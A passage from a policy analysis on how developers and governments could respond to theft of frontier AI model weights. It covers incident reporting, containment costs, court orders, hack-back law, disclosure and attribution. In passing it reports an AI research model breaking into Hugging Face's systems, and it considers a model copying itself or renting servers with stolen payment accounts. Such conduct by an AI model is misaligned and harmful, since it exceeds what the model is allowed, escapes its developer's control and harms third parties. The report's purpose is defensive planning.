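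Some critics of the June order would still give the government a power of this kind. The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress may have to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to compulsory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional veto. Only days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power to block dangerous models, provided the law protected companies from arbitrary decisions. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) proposes building free-speech protections into any licensing of weights, although it is unclear whether weights are speech. Free speech is less of a problem in theft cases, because an order to isolate a server doesn't stop anyone from publishing something they want to publish.

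### A regime modelled on aviation, nuclear power and biology

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) describes what a more orderly power might look like. Ortega, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, starts with nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms, where the worst accidents could kill thousands of people within months. These industries already have official procedures for incidents, and Ortega expects AI to pose comparable threats soon.

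Under the proposal, the developer writes a "national security case" before releasing a model. This is a structured argument that the model does not pose a threat to national security, with evidence for each step. One step might be the claim that the model can't help an amateur find and exploit software flaws. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in the document.

A developer that discovers an incident must notify a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest. The agency coordinates emergency containment if appropriate. Afterwards, it may investigate the cause, with extensive access to the model and relevant documents. It may then require better security from every developer to which the lessons apply, including those that had no incident.

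This definition would fix much of the problem with the American state laws, which do not cover a theft of weights until somebody is hurt. If a developer's case relies on safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests, a completed theft clearly weakens the case because the thief can remove those safeguards. The developer would then have to report the theft the next day. A blocked attempt could also count if it revealed that an attacker had reached servers the developer had described as secure.

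Taken literally, though, the definition would include far too much, because even a single flag with a 0.09 per cent chance of being real slightly weakens the claim that the weights are safe. The agency would need to set a minimum strength of evidence, or developers would have to report every false alarm.

Ortega's regime also covers only models that the public can use, so it would have missed the internal research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Ortega mentions that developers could write the same kind of case for internal models. Leaving out internal models would make little sense after the events of 2026.

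The comparison with other industries supports the proposal's fast notice and strong powers of investigation, but gives little support for waiting until an official takes charge. When something goes wrong at a nuclear power station, the operators shut down the reactor first and inform the regulator afterwards. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and the Federal Aviation Administration writes the rules. Ortega gives both tasks to a single agency, which might then have to report that its own weak rules had contributed to a theft.

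### RAND's four models of governance

Ortega's proposal mostly concerns what happens after something has gone wrong. RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines how government could make developers secure their systems beforehand. It draws on a study of seven sets of American security rules, including those for nuclear, chemical and health care companies, and on interviews with experts from government and industry. It describes three ways to enforce common security standards for AI developers, and a fourth that relies on voluntary cooperation.

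| Approach | Strongest sanction | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law and a new government institute | Penalties and suspension of operations | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation to sell to federal agencies | Loss of authorisation | Medium | Medium | Moderate |
| Certification by an industry body | Loss of the certificate | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
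| Self-regulation with government help | None | Low | Low | Light |

The ratings are RAND's judgements, not measurements. Mitch and colleagues don't name a best approach, because the choice depends on how dangerous AI is likely to become. If AI could cause catastrophes, they think strict rules administered by the government may be justified.

Only the legal approach would give officials direct power over every high-risk developer. Federal contracts give them less leverage, as the dispute with Anthropic shows. In February 2026, according to the R Street Institute, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused to loosen limits on their use for surveillance and autonomous weapons. By June the government could no longer threaten to take that business away, which may be one reason it turned to export law.

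A suspension under RAND's legal approach would punish a company that failed to meet the standards, but it might not allow an official to stop a transfer in progress. The same law could require developers to cap outgoing data and install automatic cut-offs, which would already be working when a theft was suspected.

### Does the company bear too little of the loss?

People who want officials to direct the response to a suspected theft usually rely on three premises: the company does not bear the whole loss, the state knows things the company doesn't, and the state can act in time. Each premise is true of some thefts and some measures, but all three are rarely true at once. When they are, the developer should hand over control of the response as soon as it receives a serious alert.

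The company doesn't bear the whole loss if a thief uses the model against strangers. How much this matters depends on the response being considered. In the earlier example, a company that counted only its own loss of $200 million would need at least a 2 per cent chance that the alarm was real to justify a $2 million pause. Counting everyone's loss lowers that threshold to 0.2 per cent. A 0.8 per cent chance would therefore justify a pause only if everyone's loss counted, while a 45 per cent chance would justify one either way. For short pauses, then, public command would change the decision only when the evidence was fairly weak.

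The difference is much larger for a halt that costs $200 million. With everyone's loss included, the halt is worthwhile above 20 per cent. For the company alone, again with an even chance that waiting lets the theft finish, the formula gives

$200 million / (0.5 × $200 million) = 200 per cent,

which is impossible. The company would never order such a halt in its own interest, even if it was certain that a theft was under way. OpenAI did stop a large part of its training for two weeks without being ordered to, so real companies count more than the value of their weights, perhaps including their reputation. Still, the premise is a good argument for giving the public a say in long halts and in whether a model returns to service.

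Officials have the opposite bias. They don't pay for a halt, and an agency that is blamed for thefts but not for unnecessary shutdowns will order too many shutdowns. Whether or not the order of 12 June was unnecessary, the government took eighteen days to lift it completely, and Anthropic and its customers bore the cost. Making developers pay for more of the harm caused by stolen models would correct the company's bias without encouraging unnecessary shutdowns, although no company could pay for a catastrophe.

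### Does the state know more?

Intelligence can change the meaning of an alarm completely. The earlier calculation assumed one real attempt in 1,000 days and one false alarm a day, which made a single alarm 0.09 per cent likely to be real. Suppose the NSA learns that a foreign service is now targeting the developer, so that an attempt is likely about once in 50 days. In that time there would be 50 false alarms and 0.9 real ones on average, and the probability for each alarm would be

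0.9 / (50 + 0.9) ≈ 1.8 per cent.

That is about twenty times as high, and well above the 0.2 per cent at which a pause costing $2 million becomes worthwhile, so the same flag from the same monitor would now justify stopping the machines.

An agency doesn't need to take command of the response to warn a company that someone is targeting it. Secrecy is an obstacle, because the agency may not want to reveal how it knows, and the company's on-call responder may have no security clearance. But the agency could recommend extra caution for the next month without naming its source.

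The company also knows a great deal that the state doesn't, including where every copy of the weights is and which large transfers are routine. Few officials have worked on systems like these. CISA has lost a third of its staff, and CAISI's experts know how to test a model but may never have handled an intrusion. In June, the two sides couldn't agree on how serious the jailbreak was. Closer involvement would give officials more knowledge, but the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models and threats in federal systems could make those systems a target.

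Public bodies have less to contribute when the suspect is the model itself. Foreign intelligence is of little use in that case, because the model is inside the developer's own data centre, and the best evidence is in the developer's logs. Officials would mainly contribute independence, which matters most later, when the company wants to return the model to service.

### Can officials act in time?

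A thief could send a terabyte of model weights over a one-gigabit connection in two and a quarter hours, or in a little over eight minutes if the weights were compressed first. In June, Anthropic took hours to carry out an order after receiving it. When a theft is this fast, an order that an official gives after the alarm will come too late to be useful.

The state has a chance of interrupting slower thefts. Suppose a company takes Ortega's full 24 hours to report, the agency takes another 24 to decide, and the company needs six hours to comply. The total delay of 54 hours is more than twice the length of a one-day theft, but only 18 per cent of a 12.5-day theft and about 1 per cent of a 200-day theft. The delay could be shorter, since the Commerce Department showed in June that officials can act on a Friday evening. *New FBI cyber strategy seeks faster action against hackers, larger industry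 role* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in September the FBI set a goal of warning victims faster. Meeting that goal requires staff as well as a strategy.

In most cases the developer therefore has to make the first decisions, and the state can influence them only by setting rules beforehand. It could require a cap on outgoing data and give responders a legal right to pause a run without fear for their jobs. Once the immediate danger has passed, an official has time to decide whether a long halt should continue or whether the developer has met the conditions for a restart. The developer's interests also differ most from the public's on these later decisions.

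### Would companies hide their alarms?

Any power to shut down a developer gives it a reason to keep quiet. Suppose a company believes that reporting an alarm carries a 10 per cent chance of a forced withdrawal costing $200 million. Reporting then has an expected cost of $20 million. If the alarm is 0.8 per cent likely to be real, the company's own expected loss from waiting is

0.008 × 0.5 × $200 million = $0.8 million.

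The company would lose by asking for government help even if that help were certain to save the weights. At 45 per cent, its expected loss is $45 million, and reporting is worthwhile only if the help has at least a 44 per cent chance of working. These figures are invented, but they show why fining companies that fail to report may not do much to encourage reporting. In New York and Illinois, the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, a twentieth of the expected cost of reporting.

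If a developer's own model has broken into someone else's computers, the FBI would be investigating the developer as well as helping it. Under Executive Order 14409, the attorney general is to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI for illegal access. A developer that never intended the break-in is probably safe from a hacking charge, but its lawyers may want to be sure of that before anyone calls the FBI.

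The risk that companies will conceal suspected thefts is a strong objection to an unpredictable power like the one the Commerce Department used, but a weaker objection to a power with published conditions. A law could provide that a prompt and honest report would not by itself lead to a withdrawal, and it could set the penalty for hiding a serious alarm far above $1 million. Similarly, American pilots can report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't use those reports to punish them.

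A company's promises work better if inspectors can also find what it hides. RAND's legal approach includes whistleblower protection and break-in tests by government experts. The testers know when they entered the network and what they copied, so an inspector can check whether the company's monitors detected the break-in, who received the alarm, and whether anyone recorded it.

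## Pursuing a stolen copy and limiting the harm

Once someone has stolen a copy of the weights, the developer can try to stop it from spreading and warn the people it endangers. American law severely limits how the developer can pursue the copy. A company may disconnect any machine on its own network, but it generally may not access a thief's machine, even to delete the stolen weights.

### A stranger's server, one hour after the alarm

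In a hypothetical case, a developer traces a one-terabyte file of weights to a server at an American hosting company an hour after an alarm. The stranger renting the server has left the file at an open web address, so staff can compare parts of it with the original without getting past a password, and they find that the parts match. A connection that delivered the file in an hour can send it elsewhere in another hour, and the developer does not know whether this has already happened.

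The times in this table are rough guesses.

| Option | Who carries it out | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the host to freeze the server | The hosting company | Minutes to days | The host may refuse |
| Seek an emergency court order | The host or the renter, under threat of punishment | Hours to days | The court needs power over whoever must obey |
| Seek a seizure under trade-secret law | Law enforcement officers | Days | It probably doesn't reach a host |
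| Call the FBI or the police | Officers, usually with a warrant | Hours to weeks | They set their own priorities |
| Delete the file | The developer | Minutes | It is generally a crime |

The developer should contact the host at once, since it needs nobody's permission to do so. Hosts' terms of service usually let them suspend a customer who stores stolen material. The developer should ask the host to disconnect the server, save its memory and disk, and keep the records of where the server has sent data. If the host deleted everything, it might destroy the only evidence of further copies. The developer shouldn't expect to receive the material, since the Stored Communications Act generally stops a host from giving a customer's files to a private company.

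A host that cannot tell whether the complaint is honest has reason to hesitate, because it could lose a customer and be sued if it suspends service wrongly. The developer can make the decision easier by sending the comparison of the files, naming a contact and promising to pay if the complaint proves wrong. If the model itself rented the server with a stolen payment account, the host will probably need less persuading, because no honest customer would lose service.

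If the host refuses, the developer's lawyers can ask a federal judge for a temporary restraining order. A judge can grant one without hearing the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm, and it lasts up to 14 days unless the court extends it. Irreparable harm is easy to explain when nobody can recall a copy. In 2020, Microsoft used an emergency order to disable the internet addresses of servers that controlled Trickbot, a criminal network of infected computers (Raghavan, Engelking and Tang, *Cyber Offense*, 2026). Google won court permission this year to take down dozens of web domains belonging to IPIDEA, which routed traffic through other people's devices. Unlike a company dismantling a criminal network, a developer chasing its weights can't choose when to go to court, so it should have a draft application ready, with sworn statements explaining what weights are.

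The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 offers a stronger remedy, which lets a court in extraordinary circumstances order officers to seize property without warning to stop a trade secret from spreading. The applicant must show, among other things, that the holder actually possesses the secret, would evade an ordinary order, and would hide or move the secret if warned. The applicant must also post security and may not take part in the seizure. The court must hold a hearing within seven days, and until then nobody may connect a seized disk to a network unless both sides agree.

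The possession condition is the obstacle in this example. The Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in its explanation of the bill that the operator of a server on which someone else had stored a secret would not face seizure, although a court could still give the operator other orders. Seizure is therefore much better suited to a disk in a former employee's home than to a copy on a rented server.

Staff should call the FBI while they are still talking to the host, even if they don't know who the thief is. Hugging Face reported its July intrusion before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would then withdraw its complaint. Officers can require a host to preserve records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while they seek a warrant for the contents.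 If the server is abroad, an American warrant has no direct force there, and formal requests for legal help often take months. Many countries, however, have a 24-hour contact point for urgent requests to preserve data.

### Why the company may not delete its own file

Deleting the file would be hack-back, which means entering someone else's computer without permission to retrieve, delete or disable stolen property. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. It also forbids intentionally damaging one by sending it a command, and damage includes making data unavailable. Authorisation has to come from whoever controls the computer, and owning the file gives the developer no rights over that computer.

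Raghavan and colleagues say the CFAA prohibits retrieving data from an attacker's network, whatever the motive. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021, when it ruled that using an authorised account for an improper purpose is not in itself a crime, but that ruling doesn't protect someone who never had permission. A 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats lets companies take defensive measures on their own systems but doesn't authorise operations against an attacker's.

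Whether a defensive measure is legal depends mostly on whether it stays inside the company's own network. A company may place a digital tripwire in its own files to report when someone opens them. If the tripwire keeps reporting after a thief has taken the file, it may violate the CFAA, so a developer should get legal advice before packaging its weights with a similar tool. Raghavan and colleagues also warn that an AI agent that defends a network automatically can make the company liable if it follows an intruder onto someone else's server, even though no employee chose to go there.

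The ban protects bystanders. Attackers often work through machines that belong to other victims, and one physical machine in a data centre may serve many customers. If Hugging Face had struck back in July, it might have damaged an outside provider's equipment, and its target would have been an American company that didn't know what its own models were doing. Anyone who suffers a loss can sue under the CFAA. Retaliation is another risk, and a private company would lack the FBI's power to deter it. When the FBI disrupted a network run by the Chinese group Flax Typhoon, the hackers tried to knock the FBI and its partners offline and gave up only when they realised whom they were attacking.

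### How courts let the FBI change private machines

Courts have allowed the FBI to do some of what companies may not. In April 2021, a federal court in Texas let it enter hundreds of privately owned email servers on which hackers had installed web shells, small programs that let an intruder return. The FBI copied the web shells as evidence, deleted them, and tried to inform the owners afterwards. It did not fix the underlying flaw or remove other malicious software. In January 2025, the Justice Department announced a larger operation in which the FBI had deleted PlugX, a spying program used by Chinese state-backed hackers, from about 4,200 American computers.

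A December 2016 change to a federal rule made such warrants easier to obtain. A judge can now authorise a remote search outside the judge's own district if someone has used technology to conceal where the data is, or if the investigation concerns damaged computers in five or more districts.

The developer in the example would hardly need this rule, because the server's location is known and officers can serve an ordinary warrant on the host. The rule could help if the thief had hidden the server. It would be less useful if thousands of people had downloaded the weights, because their computers would not be damaged. Those people might also want to keep the file, whereas the email servers' owners presumably did not want the web shell.

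The 2021 operation was also slow. Microsoft disclosed the flaws in its email software on 2 March, and the court authorised the deletions on 9 April, 38 days later. That was soon enough to clean up infected servers, but it would be far too late to catch a stolen file while there was still only one copy.

### Licences for private hackers

Several American politicians want to let private companies do more. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, a House bill from 2017, would have given a defence against CFAA charges to hacking victims who notified the FBI before entering the attacker's computer for limited purposes. It would not have protected anyone who destroyed information belonging to someone else, which implies that victims could have destroyed their own. Congress passed neither this bill nor a 2019 version.

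Other bills would revive letters of marque, the licences that once let private ships attack a country's enemies. Representative David Schweikert introduced one in August 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits* reported that Congress had taken no action on it. Senator Mike Lee introduced another on 15 July 2026. The Office of Senator Mike Lee's *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (2026) explains that licence holders would post a bond, log everything they did, and act only against foreign people and organisations responsible for cyberattacks on Americans. Nobody could sue them for actions their letter authorised, and the president could claim up to 15 per cent of the assets they recovered. This approach works for ships and perhaps for stolen cryptocurrency, because the thief no longer has what the licence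 holder takes back. Recovering a copy of stolen weights would achieve nothing unless the thief had no copies left.

The White House has been less enthusiastic about companies acting on their own. One of its officials told European counterparts that involving the private sector did not mean hack-back or letters of marque, and The Record quotes the official as saying, "We're not interested in fighting pirates with pirates." On 12 August 2026 President Trump nevertheless ordered a programme under which vetted companies may spy on foreign criminal groups and disrupt their computers on the government's behalf. According to the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), the programme's two directors, from the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security, must approve every operation in writing. A company that finds it has mistakenly hit a system in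 the United States must stop and report it.

The programme would rarely help after a theft of weights. Its purpose does not cover the American server in the example. It also does not cover an employee acting alone or a model that has copied itself, since neither is a foreign group. The memorandum excludes groups that are part of a foreign government or wholly under its direction, but officials are to assume that a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. The remaining case is a foreign criminal gang with servers abroad, where a developer could pass what it knows to a participating company, which could then propose an operation.

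Companies that take part still face considerable legal risk. The law firm Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) finds it unclear whether the CFAA's exemption for law enforcement covers them. They could also be prosecuted in the country where the server is located, and the memorandum contains no promise to cover their losses. *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 15 October that payment and protections for participating firms were still unresolved.

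### Should a developer be allowed to delete its own weights?

A narrow exception for deleting one's own weights is easier to defend than hack-back in general. The usual difficulty with hack-back is identifying the attacker. Deletion only requires the developer to recognise its own file, and a matching hash is much better evidence than most attributions. Schneier (2026), in *Is “Hackback” Official US Cybersecurity Strategy?*, rejects private counterattacks as revenge, but that objection does not apply to a developer that removes only its own file.

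American common law also provides a precedent. If goods end up on someone else's land through no fault of their owner, the owner may generally enter at a reasonable time and in a reasonable way to take them back, but must pay for any damage. An exception for weights could impose the same conditions and require notice to the FBI, as the 2017 bill did.

Speed is the best reason for an exception. Suppose the thief has made no other copy yet, but has a 50 per cent chance of making one in each hour that passes. If the developer deletes the file after ten minutes, the chance that it acts before the thief makes another copy is 0.5 to the power of one sixth, or 89 per cent. The chance falls to 50 per cent if a host deletes the file after an hour, and to less than 2 per cent if deletion has to wait six hours for a court order.

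Speed matters only while there is a single copy, though, and the developer can't know whether there is. Deleting the file may also destroy records that show where other copies went. Breaking into the thief's server, even with good intentions, makes anything found there later less convincing as evidence. The file might also be there lawfully, for instance if a licensed customer had moved it to a new provider without telling anyone. An American exception would not bind foreign courts, so it would not protect the developer in the countries where hosts are least likely to cooperate.

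A host can do the same job without most of these drawbacks. If it freezes the server within ten minutes, it also acts in time in 89 per cent of cases, and the evidence survives. Congress could require large hosts to answer such requests at any hour and to freeze a server for, say, 48 hours when they receive a sworn statement. False statements would carry a heavy penalty. An innocent customer would lose two days of service but no data. This seems a better reform than the exception, which would then matter mainly when a host refuses or is working with the thief.

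### LLaMA, Mistral and Linwei Ding

Neither of the two best-known leaks of model weights began with a break-in. One of them was LLaMA, which Meta announced on 24 February 2023, giving the weights to researchers who applied for them. On 3 March someone posted a public download link on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices to the websites GitHub and Hugging Face, but the weights were also spreading over a file-sharing network in which users pass pieces directly to one another, so there was no central host to notify. About a week after the leak, programmers were running the smallest version on laptops. Nobody recovered the copies, and in July Meta let the public download the successor, Llama 2.

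Takedown notices rely on copyright. A host that promptly removes a file after a notice is protected from liability for its customer's infringement, which makes notices effective against ordinary websites. If the customer objects, the host normally has to restore the file after 10 to 14 business days unless the developer has sued. Whether copyright covers weights is unsettled, because a computer calculates them and American copyright requires a human author. A notice is still worth sending to a host that ignores other requests, as long as the developer believes in good faith that it has a claim.

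Mistral, by contrast, left a leaked model online. In late January 2024 a user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, and people noticed that it resembled Mistral's private models. On 31 January Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked version of an old model. Instead of demanding its removal, he suggested on the download page that the user might credit Mistral. The company had better models on the way, so it lost little by leaving this one up. Doing the same would be a poor choice if the model had dangerous abilities.

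The prosecution of the former Google engineer Linwei Ding concerned trade secrets about AI, but the reported thefts did not include weights. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) lists details of Google's chips, its networking hardware, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Ding began uploading the files to a personal account in May 2022 and founded an AI company in China in 2023 while still at Google. According to the indictment, he signed a statement for Google in December 2023 saying he had deleted its confidential information, but he did not mention the uploads. The police arrested him in March 2024, 22 months after the uploads began. A developer that relies on a suspect's promise to delete its weights also risks leaving the suspect with undisclosed copies.

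In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*). Economic espionage requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign state. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, found too little evidence of such intent or knowledge and acquitted Ding on the espionage counts. The theft convictions stood because stealing trade secrets is a crime even without a link to a foreign state (The Next Web, *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*).

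On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, although each theft count carried up to ten years. Ding must also pay about $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine. Business Today reports the fine as $25,000, while Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports it as $2,500. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

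That article also reports the latest step, US sanctions imposed on Ding's business network on 19 October. They apply to Ding's company Zhisuan, the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and three related entities. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds (China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026)), but neither the sanctions nor the prison sentence recovers the files. The law behind the sanctions covers foreigners who benefit from a significant theft of trade secrets as well as those who commit it, so it can apply to a company that buys or uses stolen weights. The government first used it in February, against a Russian broker and two companies (King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026)).

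There is no known, publicly confirmed theft of a leading model's weights in 2025 or 2026. Besides the breach at Fireworks, the closest case is the unauthorised use of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. A few members of a private online forum got access on the day Anthropic announced it and were still using it when the press found out two weeks later (Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026)). The Next Web reported that Anthropic had no evidence that the access extended beyond one contractor's systems. These users could run the model but, as far as anyone knows, did not have its weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out.

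### Two thefts of hacking tools

Even if the developer can't recover every copy, it can make the stolen model less useful to the thief. Thefts of hacking tools are the closest precedent, because those tools also kept working after the theft and mainly endangered people other than their owners.

The American security company FireEye announced on 8 December 2020 that hackers, probably working for a state, had stolen the tools it used to test its customers' defences. The same day it published more than 300 countermeasures, mostly rules that other companies could load into their security software to detect the tools. It also listed the software flaws that the tools exploited, so that people could fix the most urgent ones. None of the tools used a flaw that was still secret. At that point FireEye had seen no sign that anyone had used the stolen tools.

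FireEye's open investigation also exposed a wider attack when, five days later, the company disclosed that the hackers had got in through a corrupted update from the software company SolarWinds. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Sella Nevo says the update went to 18,000 organisations, of which the attackers chose more than 200 for closer attention, including several US government departments. The attackers had gone unnoticed for about 14 months.

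The NSA took much longer to reveal what it knew. Its EternalBlue tool exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows, and according to press reports the agency had used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began offering stolen NSA tools for sale. The NSA eventually warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April.

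Microsoft released the repair 59 days before the WannaCry attack, but many people had not installed it. On 12 May, WannaCry used EternalBlue to lock more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. The NotPetya attack used EternalBlue again on 27 June. An earlier warning would have given owners more time to repair their computers. If they repaired half of the remaining vulnerable computers every 30 days, a rate invented for illustration, about a quarter would still be vulnerable after 59 days and about an eighth after 89. The NSA had known of the flaw for years, but it would have lost a useful tool by giving a warning.

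### What to tell defenders, and what a warning gives away

A developer whose weights have been stolen has some advantages over FireEye and the NSA. It still has the model and usually has more computing power than the thief, so it can run the model on important software, find flaws that the thief could find, and report them privately to the companies that can fix them. Anthropic had already given selected companies early access to Mythos without a theft prompting it. After a theft, the same work would be urgent, and the developer should start with software whose failure could kill people.

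Stolen models are also harder to defend against than stolen tools. FireEye could describe each of its tools precisely, because a tool does much the same thing every time. A model can write new attacks that published rules would not detect, and fixing a software flaw stops only the attacks that rely on it. If the model's main danger were biological, there would be no software to fix, though companies that make DNA to order could check their customers more strictly for a while.

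| What the developer could disclose | How it helps defenders | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| That a theft took place, and when | They can look for unusual attacks and put more staff on duty | The thief learns that someone has noticed |
| The model's name and version | They can test their defences against the same model | Buyers learn that a copy on offer is probably genuine |
| Dangerous abilities seen in tests | They know what to protect first | Criminals learn what the model is good for |
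| Software flaws the model can find | Software makers can repair them | A list of targets, if it leaks before the repairs |
| Hashes and other identifying marks | Hosts can look for copies | The thief learns which marks to worry about |

Hashes identify only exact copies, so they would work best in the first hours, when the file is probably unchanged. The developer could send them to the largest hosts without a public announcement.

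Different audiences need different information. A list of unrepaired flaws should go only to the companies that can repair them. Government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure need to know the model's abilities, and probably its name. The public can do little with technical details, but people need to know if a service they rely on is no longer safe, as RSA's customers did in 2011.

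Disclosure does less harm when the thief already knows what the developer would reveal. Someone who has run the model for a month would learn little from a description of its abilities, but a thief who has just taken the file may not know how good the model is, and other criminals may not know that the stolen copy exists. The developer could therefore warn defenders confidentially right away and publish when the most urgent repairs are ready. It should publish sooner if the weights appear in public or someone starts using them in attacks, because silence would then protect only the company.

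Defenders also need tools as capable as the thief's. A thief can remove the safeguards from a stolen copy and so avoid the refusals that hindered Hugging Face's investigators in July. A developer that issues a warning should offer the recipients supervised access to the same model, with fewer refusals for defensive work. Somebody could misuse these accounts, as the outsiders who got into Mythos did, but the developer can close them.

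All of this can begin before a theft is proven. When two independent monitors agree and the chance of a theft is about 45 per cent, a private search for software flaws would avoid the needless alarm that a public announcement might cause. Even if the weights were never stolen, the software makers will have repaired real flaws.

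## What states can do against a thief or an uncontrolled copy

A warning helps people defend themselves but does not stop a thief from using the model. Governments have authority that companies lack to act against the thief, such as by cutting off the thief's supply of chips or attacking the thief's computers. These measures depend on attribution, or establishing who was behind the intrusion. If the model is running on its own, there may be nobody to punish, and most of the remaining options are worse.

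### How certain must attribution be?

Investigators usually begin with the machines an intruder used, then try to work out who operated them and whether a government gave the orders. The evidence tends to get weaker at each step. American intelligence agencies' 2015 analytic standards define "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" as 80 to 95 per cent. The agencies separately rate their confidence in a conclusion as low, moderate or high, depending on the quality of the evidence.

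Before retaliating, officials need to know both that a theft took place and who committed it. Suppose two independent monitors both report a theft, which puts the chance of a real one at 45 per cent, and officials are 70 per cent sure that, if there was a theft, a particular foreign service committed it. The chance that this service stole the weights is then 0.45 × 0.7, or about 32 per cent, so retaliation would probably punish it for something it had not done.

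Early guesses about who is responsible can also be completely wrong. For about a week after the break-in at Hugging Face, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. If a government had blamed a hostile state because of the attack's scale and retaliated, it would have acted against a country that had no part in it.

| Measure | Evidence it usually needs | Effect on a stolen copy | Main drawback |
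|---|---|---|---|
| Public naming | Officials' own judgement | None directly, though it warns buyers and hosts | It shows the thief what officials know |
| Indictment | Probable cause against particular people | None, unless police can reach them | Suspects often stay abroad |
| Sanctions | An official finding against a person or company | Makes it harder to sell access to the model | Weak against those who do no business with the West |
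| Export controls | Specific facts suggesting a security risk | Limits the chips available to run it | Also hurts exporters and their customers |
| Covert disruption of computers | Whatever national leaders consider enough | May interrupt it on known servers | Bystanders may suffer, and the other side may strike back |

In the earlier example, a 0.2 per cent chance of theft justified a $2 million pause. Sanctions or an attack on another country's computers require far stronger evidence, because a mistake harms an innocent party and may start a conflict. Waiting for that evidence also does less harm than waiting during containment, since most of these measures can't recall the copy anyway. Disruption is an exception because it is useful only while officials know where the copies are.

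### The advisory of 8 September 2026

American agencies often name foreign hackers. On 26 August 2026, for example, NSA (2026) announced a joint warning about a China-linked hacking group called QTFY. Two weeks later, NSA, CISA and FBI published the nearest precedent for a theft of weights, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

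The advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. It describes distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and alleges that Moonshot used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. The agencies state the accusations against the companies as fact, but say only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is a much weaker charge than having ordered them.

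Some dates in the published evidence are inconsistent. The advisory lists models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. One of them is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025, and most of the others came out after R1's first release in January 2025. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions of R1 and V3, and the agencies presumably have evidence they did not publish. But other countries will probably notice such discrepancies when a government asks them to support sanctions.

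The advisory's three recommendations are all for American AI companies. It advises them to look for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that the data is worth less, and share information with one another and with cloud providers. It proposes no punishment.

China replied the next day. Its commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). The ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies.

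By mid-October, the United States had not put any of the companies on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). American exporters need a licence to sell controlled goods to companies on that list. Anthropic, meanwhile, had made its models harder to distil. In November, new American restrictions threatened Chinese developers' access to chips in overseas data centres. If Moonshot loses that access completely, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Washington had been restricting China's access to chips for years, so the new restrictions are weak evidence that it was responding to distillation.

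Diplomacy had already limited what the United States was willing to do. According to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026), the White House held back from blacklisting DeepSeek over its alleged help to China's military and intelligence services, to avoid raising tensions before a meeting between the two countries' presidents. The White House had issued a memo about distillation in April, which Axios covered in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) shortly before President Trump was due to visit Beijing. A formal protest to China followed. A critic in Lawfare thought these steps resembled Washington's ineffective responses to 20 years of intellectual-property theft.

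Distillation is not theft of weights, because the distiller never has the original model and loses access to it if the developer closes the distiller's accounts. Distillation may also be easier to attribute, since millions of exchanges over two years leave many more traces than one transfer lasting a few hours. The advisory shows that the United States is willing to name Chinese companies publicly, but it is therefore weak evidence of how quickly or confidently officials could name a weight thief.

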